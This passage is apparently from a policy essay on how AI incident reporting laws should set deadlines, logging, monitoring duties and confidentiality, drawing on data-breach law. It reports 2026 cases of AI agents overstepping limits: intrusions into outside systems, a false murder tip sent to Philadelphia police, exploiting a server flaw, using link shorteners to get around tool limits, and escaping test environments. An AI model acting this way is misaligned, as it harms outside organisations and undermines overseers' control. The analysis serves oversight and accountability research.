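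Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, reaches a similar conclusion about the wiki, which suffered even less damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the incident doesn't fit neatly into either relevant category in the EU's code of practice, security breaches or serious harm. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, because the one event it reported, the Hugging Face intrusion, appears to be the worst of those known.

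OpenAI may therefore have had a good legal reason not to report. It would be more troubling if OpenAI made no decision because it did not know about the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) writes that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell the maintainers. He considers both bad. Better monitoring would help with the first problem, and a larger penalty would help with the second.

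Laube and Böhme described this problem, and the public evidence doesn't resolve it. The wiki incident is clearer. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Reuters also reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

A company may also stay silent for reasons other than concealment. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to tell the Australian government about the intrusion into its Medicare statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its internal investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

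### Decision logs and outside audit for AI developers

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against the company's intentions. It also published six reports on events it had found during training and evaluation. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). None of the events seems to have met a legal reporting threshold, so the framework gives the public information that the law does not require OpenAI to disclose. But OpenAI still chooses what to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed the framework but pointed out that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

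A legislature could require the same kind of record by copying Article 33(5) of the GDPR. The developer would log every event of certain kinds, such as a model getting into an outside system without permission, including events the developer didn't have to report. Each entry would give the date, the evidence, the person who decided whether to report the event, and any part of the legal test that the event failed. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents, but not events that the provider has decided aren't serious.

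In the RubyGems case, a log would have distinguished between the two possibilities Willison describes. An entry from May stating that the agents had caused no serious harm would show that OpenAI knew and made a judgement, which the AI Office could then dispute. No entry would mean that OpenAI had either failed to notice more than 2,000 uploads or left them out of the log. If the law required both adequate monitoring and a complete log, the office could act in either case without proving which had happened.

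Alaska's approach would go further by requiring developers to send the authority each decision not to report an event. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency could read a few dozen short notices a year and ask questions about any that seem unusual.

A presumption like HIPAA's would change the result in doubtful cases. The law could presume that any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is reportable unless the developer shows a low probability of harm. The HIPAA factors would need only small changes to cover what the model could reach, whose system it was, whether the model took or altered anything, and whether the developer had contained it. OpenAI said that it could not confirm whether its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. That uncertainty weighs against reporting under the current laws, but with a presumption OpenAI would have had to report unless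 it could rule the attempts out or show that they had failed.

A log of embarrassing events is useful to anyone who sues the company, so its lawyers might draft bland entries or discourage staff from investigating. To reduce this risk, a legislature could limit the use of logs in private lawsuits while still letting the regulator see them.

Somebody needs to check the logs. An outside auditor could take a week of records of what a developer's agents did, search them for unauthorised access to other systems, and see whether each case is in the log. The audits that Illinois will require could do this, and Fischer and Presta note that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to controls and audits under a voluntary agreement with the White House. These audits would help with reporting only if the auditor examined the raw records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*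 already has sections on detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, but an auditor who confirmed only that such procedures existed could have missed the RubyGems incident.

The developer will usually choose and pay the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient. Employees are a useful check on both. A single engineer with access to the logs can raise the probability of discovery more than an annual audit does. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but the protection is weakest for events like the RubyGems incident, which was neither catastrophic nor clearly reportable.

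## Deadlines and when the clock starts

Every reporting deadline has a length, such as 72 hours, and a starting point, such as the moment the company discovered the event. The choice of starting point can move a deadline by months, but arguments about reporting laws tend to be about the length. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes New York's 72-hour limit, far shorter than California's 15 days, as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the RAISE Act.

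Suppose an intruder copies the clothing shop's customer file on 1 March. An employee notices on 1 June, and on 20 June the shop's lawyers conclude that the law requires a notice. A 30-day limit would end on 31 March if it ran from the occurrence, on 1 July if it ran from discovery, and on 20 July if it ran from the decision. The shop could not meet the first deadline, and it could postpone the last one by taking longer to decide. Most breach laws therefore count from discovery or something close to it.

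### The clocks in breach law

| Law | Who must hear | Limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours | The organisation becomes aware of the breach |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Investors | Four business days | The company decides that the incident is material |
| California breach law | Customers | 30 days | The company discovers the breach or hears of it from someone else |
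| HIPAA rules | Patients | 60 days | The organisation discovers the breach, or would have with reasonable diligence |

The EU's data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. It can therefore spend a short time investigating an alert before the 72 hours begin. If a hotel's security software raises an alert on Friday evening, and technicians confirm on Saturday morning that an intruder copied the guest list, the report is due on Tuesday morning, because weekend hours count.

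The hotel won't know everything by Tuesday, so the GDPR allows it to report in phases. It can give a rough number of guests first and add later that the file included passport scans, provided it does so without undue further delay. If it misses the deadline, it must still report and explain why it is late.

Ireland's case against Twitter depended on when the clock started. In late December 2018, an outside researcher told Twitter about a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. By 3 January, lawyers at the American parent company were treating the bug as an incident, but by mistake nobody told the data protection officer until 7 January. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users, notified the Irish authority the next day and argued that it had only just learned of the breach. The authority decided that the subsidiary should have been aware by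 3 January at the latest, which made the report about two days late. Without that ruling, a company could have delayed the start of the clock by being slow to report a breach internally.

The SEC's clock starts later, when a company decides that an incident is material, so a company could gain time by not deciding. To prevent this, the rule requires the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. As an example of unreasonable delay, the SEC described a board committee that deliberately puts off its meeting to decide. Companies can add missing details in an amended filing.

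Letters to individuals have longer deadlines because they take more preparation. The company has to work out whose data the intruder took, find current addresses and set up a phone line for questions. An authority can use an incomplete report, but a customer can do little with a letter that doesn't say which data was stolen.

### Whether fixed limits work

There is little evidence that fixed deadlines make companies notify sooner. Researchers have compared identity theft before and after states adopted breach laws, but this measures the effect of having a law, not a deadline. Comparing states with and without deadlines is also difficult, because a company with customers in many states may send all its letters by the earliest deadline. A 30-day limit in one state could therefore speed up notices in states that have no limit.

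There is also little evidence on whether short limits lower the quality of reports. European data protection authorities support extending the GDPR's limit from 72 to 96 hours, which suggests that they would accept a day's delay for better reports or fewer hasty ones, but this is informed opinion rather than measurement. Some of the early SEC filings concerned attacks that the companies had not found to be material. The SEC's deadline begins only after a finding of materiality, so those companies filed early by choice, and their filings are weak evidence that a short deadline leads companies to file before they know much.

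A legislature therefore can't use breach law to determine whether 72 hours works better than 15 days. Phased reporting makes the choice less important, because a short first report can come quickly and the analysis can follow later.

### The clocks in the AI laws

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours in an emergency. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured as a result. Suppose a developer discovers in March that a thief has copied its weights, and learns in August that the thief used them to injure someone in June. The 15 days start in August, five months after the developer discovered the theft.

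New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the text of the RAISE Act's reporting section, starts the 72-hour clock at either a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The section doesn't specify which applies if they fall on different days. A developer could argue that it may choose, but the earlier date seems to count, because the facts will normally come first and the second starting point would otherwise have no purpose. On that reading, a developer cannot gain time by delaying its determination, as a company might under the SEC's rule. The federal law on critical-infrastructure attacks also counts 72 hours from a reasonable belief. Illinois also has a 72-hour limit.

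The EU varies the reporting deadline with the severity of the outcome. Article 73 of the AI Act sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act requires reports only "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines.

| Result | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
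| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as stolen weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Article 73 normally requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

The deadlines in the two columns also start at different moments. Under the code, the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, while under Article 73 it starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a clinic. Suppose a clinic realises on 3 May that its AI assistant contributed to a patient's death, but doesn't tell the provider until 12 May. If the clinic's knowledge starts the clock, the provider's ten days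 end on 13 May, the day after it first hears of the death. This seems harsh on the provider, but it gives providers a reason to make it easy for clinics to contact them.

The EU's rules rely on phased reporting. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. Developers who follow the code update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York allow developers to amend a report when they learn more, but don't require them to. A developer could comply with either law by submitting a few sentences before it understood the event and never adding to them.

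### One event, several clocks

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, copies an Irish hospital's patient records, and then wipes the hospital's servers. A patient dies because of the disruption. The hospital notices the breach on a Monday morning, and the developer learns a week later that its model was responsible.

- The hospital must report to Ireland's data protection authority by Thursday of the first week.
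- The developer, if it follows the EU's code, must report to the AI Office by Wednesday of the second week.
- It must report to New York by Thursday of the second week.
- It must report to California by the Tuesday of the fourth week.
- If it is a listed company, it must tell investors within four business days of deciding that the event is material.

The developer would be describing the same event to several agencies while still trying to contain it. SB 53 lets a developer follow a qualifying federal rule instead, which could remove some of this work because the federal rule need not require a separate report to California. But a rule with a 60-day limit would probably be too lenient to qualify. A developer that chose the federal rule and missed its deadline would also violate California's act. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy at the same time, which takes almost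 no extra work and means the state doesn't depend on a federal agency to inform it.

An equivalence rule helps only when reports cover the same matter. The hospital's report is about its patients' data and the developer's is about its model, so neither could replace the other.

### The false murder tip

Anthropic tested a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model claimed to recall seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

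The police never acted on the tip, because their system treated it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that officers found it only after Anthropic told them where to look.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on this and other unintended actions |

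The event would not have qualified under SB 53 because it injured nobody. The next table assumes that it did qualify, and applies each deadline length to each starting point. It also assumes that the decision came on 7 October, because Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review.

| Limit | From occurrence (18 July) | From discovery (28 September) | From decision (7 October) |
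|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California and New York, imminent danger) | 19 July | 29 September | 8 October |
| 72 hours (GDPR, New York, Illinois) | 21 July | 1 October | 10 October |
| Four business days (SEC) | 23 July | 2 October | 14 October |
| 15 days (California; EU, most serious incidents) | 2 August | 13 October | 22 October |
| 30 days (California breach letters) | 17 August | 28 October | 6 November |
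| 60 days (HIPAA) | 16 September | 27 November | 6 December |

Every deadline in the first column passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. In the second column, whether the notice is on time depends on the length of the deadline. If the notice to the police on 7 October had been the required report, it would have been six days late under a 72-hour limit and six days early under California's 15 days. New York's 72 hours would probably have started on 28 September too, because Anthropic had the facts available then. In the third column, the notice meets every deadline because Anthropic gave it on the day the clock started.

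Moving from the shortest limit in the table to the longest adds 59 days. Moving from occurrence to discovery adds 72.

Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) shortened this to a complaint that the company took two months to report the incident, but detection took 72 of the 81 days. The nine days between detection and reporting are harder to excuse than their number suggests. Police said that Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). So Anthropic knew enough that day to warn police that the tip was false, and could have sent the results of its review later. Those nine days would have mattered if detectives had been working on the tip.

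The tip was one of several events in the October report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

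### A duty to look

The evidence of the false tip was in Anthropic's records for 72 days without anyone finding it. Even a one-hour deadline could not have shortened that period if it started at discovery. If the law requires a company to report what it discovers but doesn't require it to look, the company can postpone its deadline indefinitely by not reading its logs.

Breach law has the same weakness. Intruders entered the reservation system of the Starwood hotel group in 2014, and Marriott, which bought the group in 2016, did not discover them until September 2018. The reporting deadline was of little use to guests whose data had been exposed for four years. Britain's data protection regulator made no finding that Marriott had reported late and had to rely on the GDPR's separate duty to keep data secure. It fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020 for security failures that included inadequate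 monitoring of its databases and privileged accounts.

AI developers can miss events for a long time even when searching for them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as severe.

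Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the false tip. The wider search was for signs of intrusion, and a model doesn't intrude on a system by filling in a public form. A duty to search would therefore have to specify what to look for as well as how much to read.

Late detection also gives a model time to repeat its mistake. Novaknown, citing other outlets' accounts of a *New York Times* report, writes that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If Anthropic had noticed the first and checked where else its agents were submitting forms, it might have prevented the other 19 and the false tip.

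Existing AI laws only partly require companies to look for incidents. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of" serious incidents, and providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow what they publish, but each developer sets its own standard, so one could comply fully by promising to review its test records once a year and then doing so.

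A more useful rule might require a developer to review the records of any test with live internet access within 14 days. Under that rule, Anthropic should have found the false tip by 1 August. A 72-hour reporting limit would then have ended on 4 August, 64 days before the police heard. Even California's 15-day limit would have ended on 16 August, so a long deadline with a duty to review records would have produced a much earlier report than a short deadline without that duty.

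The law would also have to define discovery for a company whose monitoring is automated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts events into categories, that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action and alerts a human. If nobody opens the alert for a month, the clock should arguably run from the alert. But it can't run from every automated flag, because the first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million records and the search ended with the same four incidents. A workable rule might give the company a few days to examine a serious alert, then start the clock whether or not anyone had looked.

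Developers would object to the cost. No team of people could read 9.2 million records, so Anthropic had Claude review them. At an assumed one cent per record, that review would cost $92,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but less so for a start-up. A legislature could limit the duty to large developers, as California does with its requirement to publish frameworks. It could also let developers avoid the work by removing the risk. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, and tests without internet access need much less checking for harm to outsiders.

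Privacy becomes harder to protect when the duty extends beyond a developer's own tests. Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and many businesses pay for a service that doesn't keep their data. A broad duty to monitor would pressure developers to store and examine these conversations. Intruders could then steal the stored personal data, so a rule meant to reveal AI incidents could lead to larger data breaches. EU law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need.

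The false tip and the four intrusions all happened in Anthropic's own evaluations, which involved no customer conversations to protect. A duty to look could begin with such evaluations and with agents that developers run inside their own companies. A developer could scan customers' conversations automatically as the model responds, and keep only the flagged exchanges and overall rates. Such scanning would miss harms that are visible only when someone rereads months of messages, and some customers would object even to that.

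A developer that checks carefully for incidents also finds more to report and attracts more criticism. Anthropic discovered the false tip because it had chosen to review old tests, and the police then rebuked it and news outlets around the world covered the story. A competitor that had never reviewed its records would have had nothing to disclose. As long as these reviews are voluntary, the companies that do the most of them will appear to have the worst models.

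## Public notices and confidential reports

The false murder tip brought Anthropic bad press because the company published what it had found. A confidential report to a government agency would have spared it most of that press. But the public would not have learned about the incident, and someone would still have had to tell the Philadelphia police that the tip was false. A reporting law has to specify who is told about an incident as well as how soon.

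Breach laws rely mainly on publicity. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) traces the case for publicity to two phrases. "Right to know" means that people who learn of a breach can protect themselves, for example by closing an account or freezing their credit file so that nobody can borrow in their name. "Sunlight as a disinfectant" means that companies will improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending notification letters. Critics replied that the letters waste money if breaches rarely lead to identity theft.

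### Effects on identity theft

States adopted their breach laws at different times, so researchers can measure the laws' effect by comparing states. Romanosky and colleagues used identity-theft complaints from each state to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They compared the change in states that had adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that had not, which controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%.

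Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known source, so a 6.1% cut in thefts caused by breaches would lower the total by only about 2%. The data is incomplete because many victims never complain and many don't know how the thief got their details.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) studied a longer period. They also found a significant fall in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. The laws may have stopped working as notices became routine. Or national companies may have already applied the early states' rules everywhere, so the later laws changed little. In that case, a comparison between states would miss much of the benefit.

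The format of notices may matter too. Since January 2016, California has required companies to write them under set headings, such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do". In *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?*, Kesari (2022) studied the effect of California's 2016 standards on complaints about medical identity theft, in which someone uses another person's details to get treatment or bill an insurer. He estimated that the standards reduced these complaints by 3.5 per 100,000 people, or about 1,400 in a state of 39 million. Anything else that changed only in California at that time could have distorted this estimate.

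Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, then estimated the effect of individual provisions across the country. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, weighted so that their earlier identity-theft figures closely matched the adopting state's. The estimated effect is the difference in identity theft between the two after adoption.

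| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports | Change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% | −4.50 |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.58% | −10.67 |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% | −10.43 |
| Fixed time limit for notices | −9.32% | −7.88 |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.40% | −3.66 |
| Notice required if a thief takes encrypted data and its key | −11.46% | −15.65 |
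| No exemption for breaches the company judges harmless | +4.91% | +5.15 |

In a state of 10 million people, the duty to tell a regulator corresponds to about 1,070 fewer reports a year, and the basic duty to tell customers corresponds to about 450 fewer. Kesari puts little weight on the basic duty, whose effect varied widely between states. He suggests that regulators have more expertise and resources than customers, but his method can't show why the duty to tell a regulator works.

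Kesari's estimate is evidence for reporting to regulators, which the AI laws rely on, but not for keeping those reports confidential, because breach reports to state regulators are often public. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) tracks 20 state agencies and the federal health department, and 19 of these 21 sources published filings in the first half of the year.

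The last row of the table is some evidence against strict triggers, because states that required notice even of breaches the company considered harmless had more identity theft afterwards. Kesari argues that a company must investigate before it can claim a harm exemption, and that the investigation, or the hope of avoiding a notice, leads it to improve its security. But an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff found that harm exemptions increase identity theft, and the two studies also disagree about time limits and encryption. Both found that telling regulators helps. Neither finding on harm exemptions is strong evidence against a strict trigger for reports to an AI agency, because the row concerns letters to consumers.

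Kesari's estimate for time limits also deserves caution. Sullivan and Maniff found that time limits increase identity theft, and Kesari's comparison states matched worst, on average, for that provision. The estimate measures identity theft, so it doesn't show how much sooner people received notification letters.

### Effects on companies

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tracked the software running the websites of 213,810 companies to test whether disclosure laws lead companies to improve their security. Old versions contain known flaws, and the paper found that companies using them were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed its breach law, companies based there ran software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. By one estimate the difference was about ten days, though it was closer to a month for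 the most visited sites. The comparison probably understates the effect, because the law also applied to companies elsewhere that had Californian customers.

Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in the number or size of breaches. But counting breaches is a poor test because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, companies report more breaches once a law obliges them to, which could hide a real improvement. Some comparisons of individual companies do find fewer breaches after the laws took effect.

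Publicizing a breach is supposed to work by driving customers away. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for this effect after a 2014 breach at Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores, in which criminals stole 56 million card numbers. They had data on weekly debit card sales through one large bank at 302 stores. Of these, 188 had a branch of the main rival, Lowe's, within three miles, so customers could easily switch, and the other 114 did not. If the breach had driven customers away, sales should have fallen more at the stores with a Lowe's nearby.

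The estimated difference in sales was almost zero, but the margin of error was about 18 percentage points either way, so sales alone can't rule out a substantial loss. The number of visits is more informative. Visits rose by about 1% at the stores near a rival, with a margin of about 6 points, so a drop of more than 5% is unlikely. The data cover only one retailer over eleven weeks, and customers may have thought that Lowe's was no safer.

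Home Depot does not seem to have expected to lose customers either. In its statement to investors that September, the company warned about the costs of liability, lawsuits and repairs but did not mention lost sales. For a company in that position, the main reason to fear a notice is being sued.

### What recipients do with a notice

When ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring to about 163,000 people in 2005, fewer than 10% accepted. In a RAND Corporation survey published in 2016, 62% of people who recalled a breach notice said they had accepted an offer of free monitoring, but only 11% said they had stopped dealing with the company. These percentages may be too high, because people who threw a notice away are less likely to remember getting it. In 2021, Peter Mayer and colleagues showed 413 people the breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had not known about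 74% of those breaches.

Americans now get many breach notices. In a survey of 1,040 consumers for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), 80% had received at least one in the past year, and nearly 40% had received between three and five. Companies issued an estimated 471 million notices in the first half of 2026, although one breach at the education platform Canvas accounted for 275 million of them.

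The notices also contain less information about attacks than they used to. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that helps victims, nearly every organisation explained in 2020 how its breach had happened. The share of notices with no information about the attack was 45% in 2023, 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports a record 76% for the first half of 2026.

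Privacy Rights Clearinghouse gives a much lower figure for the same six months, 34% of breaches with no disclosed cause. The two organisations probably differ on what counts as disclosing a cause. The Clearinghouse attributes 58% of breaches to hacking, and a company can admit that it was hacked without explaining how the hackers got in.

The explanation is useful to customers and to other companies. A customer who learns that the thieves logged in with passwords stolen from another site knows to stop reusing her own. If they came in through a flaw in a supplier's software, every other company that uses the software needs to fix it.

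### Lawyers and the written record

A clear account of how a breach happened also helps the people who sue over it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares for litigation. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing the bank. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court decided that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons even without litigation.

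For a study published in 2023, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about how companies respond to this risk. They found that lawyers often run the whole response to a breach. The lawyers hire the technical investigators, may tell them not to write a final report or make recommendations, and limit who inside the company sees the findings. The engineers who have to repair the network may therefore never read how the intruder got in, and insurers struggle to learn which defences work.

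Interviews can't establish how often this happens. A lawyer could also object that companies would investigate less if everything they wrote could be used against them. The three scholars partly accept this argument. They propose protecting an investigation's documents whether or not a lawyer is in charge, and adding a duty to disclose specific findings.

AI developers are under the same pressure. Suppose an engineer writes in an incident report that a monitoring system missed an agent's intrusion for six days because nobody had been assigned to read its alerts. Engineers at other developers could learn more from that sentence than from the rest of the report, but a plaintiff would also most want to show it to a jury. California is already suing OpenAI and Alabama is demanding the company's records, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the engineer to explain the failure by phone instead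 of in writing.

### The critical-infrastructure law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) tries to get candid reports by restricting what anyone can do with them. Operators in covered sectors will have to report a substantial cyberattack to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24. In return, the law gives them several protections:

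- Nobody can obtain the report under federal or state freedom-of-information laws.
- Sending it does not waive legal privilege or the protection of trade secrets.
- Nobody can use it as evidence in court, or demand it in a lawsuit.
- Regulators cannot base enforcement against the operator on information they obtained solely from the report, except where they accept it in place of one of their own.
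- CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it warns other operators or the public.

The law protects the report but not the underlying facts. If a water company tells CISA that it never changed a default password, people who sue the company cannot quote the report. They can still demand the company's system records and question its engineers under oath.

An operator that doesn't report takes a greater risk than one that does. CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. Lawyers can therefore give straightforward advice to report, which is unusual in this field.

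Operators don't have to file reports under the law until CISA issues its final rule, so nobody can yet say how well the bargain works. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, three and a half years after the law was enacted, and moved its target to May 2026.

### Confidentiality in the AI laws

California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, including those from members of the public, from the state's public-records law. The California Legislature said the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. On the web page for the state's reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially.

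The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55 applies this rule to information about general-purpose models with systemic risk. The rule covers a report's contents, but the Commission still told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems.

New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger computer security. These general exceptions would protect most of the sensitive material in a recent incident report, even without a blanket exemption like California's.

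| | CIRCIA | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | Authorities must protect confidential content |
| Does the law bar its use in private lawsuits? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the law bar its use in enforcement against the reporter? | Mostly | No | No |
| Does the law require regular public summaries? | Yes, quarterly and anonymised | Annually from 2027, anonymised | Not in the articles on incident reports |

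SB 53 therefore keeps a report from journalists, but it does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy or the attorney general from using the report to bring a case. The state may also share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. A developer's lawyers have nearly as much reason to keep an SB 53 report short as they would a public notice, and the act requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

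California's annual summaries may also contain very little. The Office of Emergency Services must anonymize and combine the incidents it has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. This works for data breaches, where one hospital is hard to identify among hundreds, but only a few companies train frontier models. If the office reviews two incidents in a year and describes them in any detail, people in the industry will probably guess which companies were involved. To prevent this, the office may have to leave out everything except the number of incidents.

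The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Keeping incident reports confidential would limit their value for that purpose, because state officials with access could use them but outside researchers and other developers could not.

### Who can act on news of an AI incident

Breach notices are meant for people who can act on them, for example by cancelling a card or freezing their credit. A ChatGPT user who learns that a model falsified a log inside OpenAI has no comparable step to take. She could switch to another company's chatbot, but she cannot tell whether it is safer, since its developer may have disclosed less. Notices to users are worth sending mainly when the flaw affects a decision they are about to make. If a model gives wrong advice about two drugs, patients and clinics need a prompt public warning,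 like a product recall.

An organisation that an AI agent has broken into is in a much better position to act. It can change its passwords, look for software the agent left behind, and check whether its records are still accurate. To do this, it needs to know when the intrusion took place, which accounts and machines the agent reached, what the agent copied or altered, and who at the developer can answer questions.

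Yet none of the AI reporting duties requires the developer to contact such a victim. Breach laws don't require it either, because they put the duty to notify on the victim, which may not know that anything has happened.

The events of 2026 show why prompt notice matters. If OpenAI recognised that its own agents were behind May's flood of RubyGems packages, promptly telling the maintainers might have prevented the uploads in June. The Australian government could have checked its Medicare statistics portal a month sooner if OpenAI had notified it immediately.

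The case for shaming is harder to judge. If shoppers kept going to Home Depot after it lost their card numbers, chatbot users will probably not leave over an intrusion that did them no harm. Large business customers might leave, because they negotiate contracts and employ people to assess suppliers. Nobody has measured how either group responds. But legislators and prosecutors did respond to the public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, and a confidential report would have reached fewer of them.

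Publicity also warns other companies about mistakes they may be making themselves. This matters more for AI than for data breaches because several developers build similar agents and test them in similar ways. If an agent gets out of its test environment, other developers need to know how it got out, but breach notices increasingly omit that kind of detail.

### Three audiences, three documents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable tend to require opposite reporting designs. People report more freely when they don't fear punishment, as in aviation's confidential scheme, but to hold a company responsible, someone must be able to use the report against it. Few systems do both well, so a government that wants both may need separate channels.

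An AI law could separate them by audience and time. The limits below are illustrative.

| Document | Who receives it | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | The agency | 72 hours after discovery | What the developer knows so far, including guesses about the cause |
| Direct notice | Any organisation or person whose systems or data the model reached | 24 hours after the developer identifies them | What the model did there, and what to check or change |
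| Public account | Everyone | 90 days after discovery | What happened, why, and what the developer has changed |

European law already does something similar for cyberattacks. Under the NIS2 directive, operators of important services send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72, and normally a final report a month after that. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers about incidents likely to disrupt the service. The authority can inform the public itself or require the operator to do so. The 90 days in the table match the time security researchers commonly give a software company to fix a flaw before they publish it.

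The main objection to any confidential stage is that it protects companies from embarrassment in the name of safety. An agency may be too friendly with the few companies it oversees, or too short-staffed to read their reports. Meanwhile, a developer can keep selling a model it knows has done damage. Temporary secrecy can also become permanent if a company keeps saying its investigation is unfinished.

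A fixed publication date deals with the last of these problems, if developers must justify anything they leave out. SB 53 already has a suitable rule for the safety documents it requires developers to publish. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature could apply the same rule to incident accounts.

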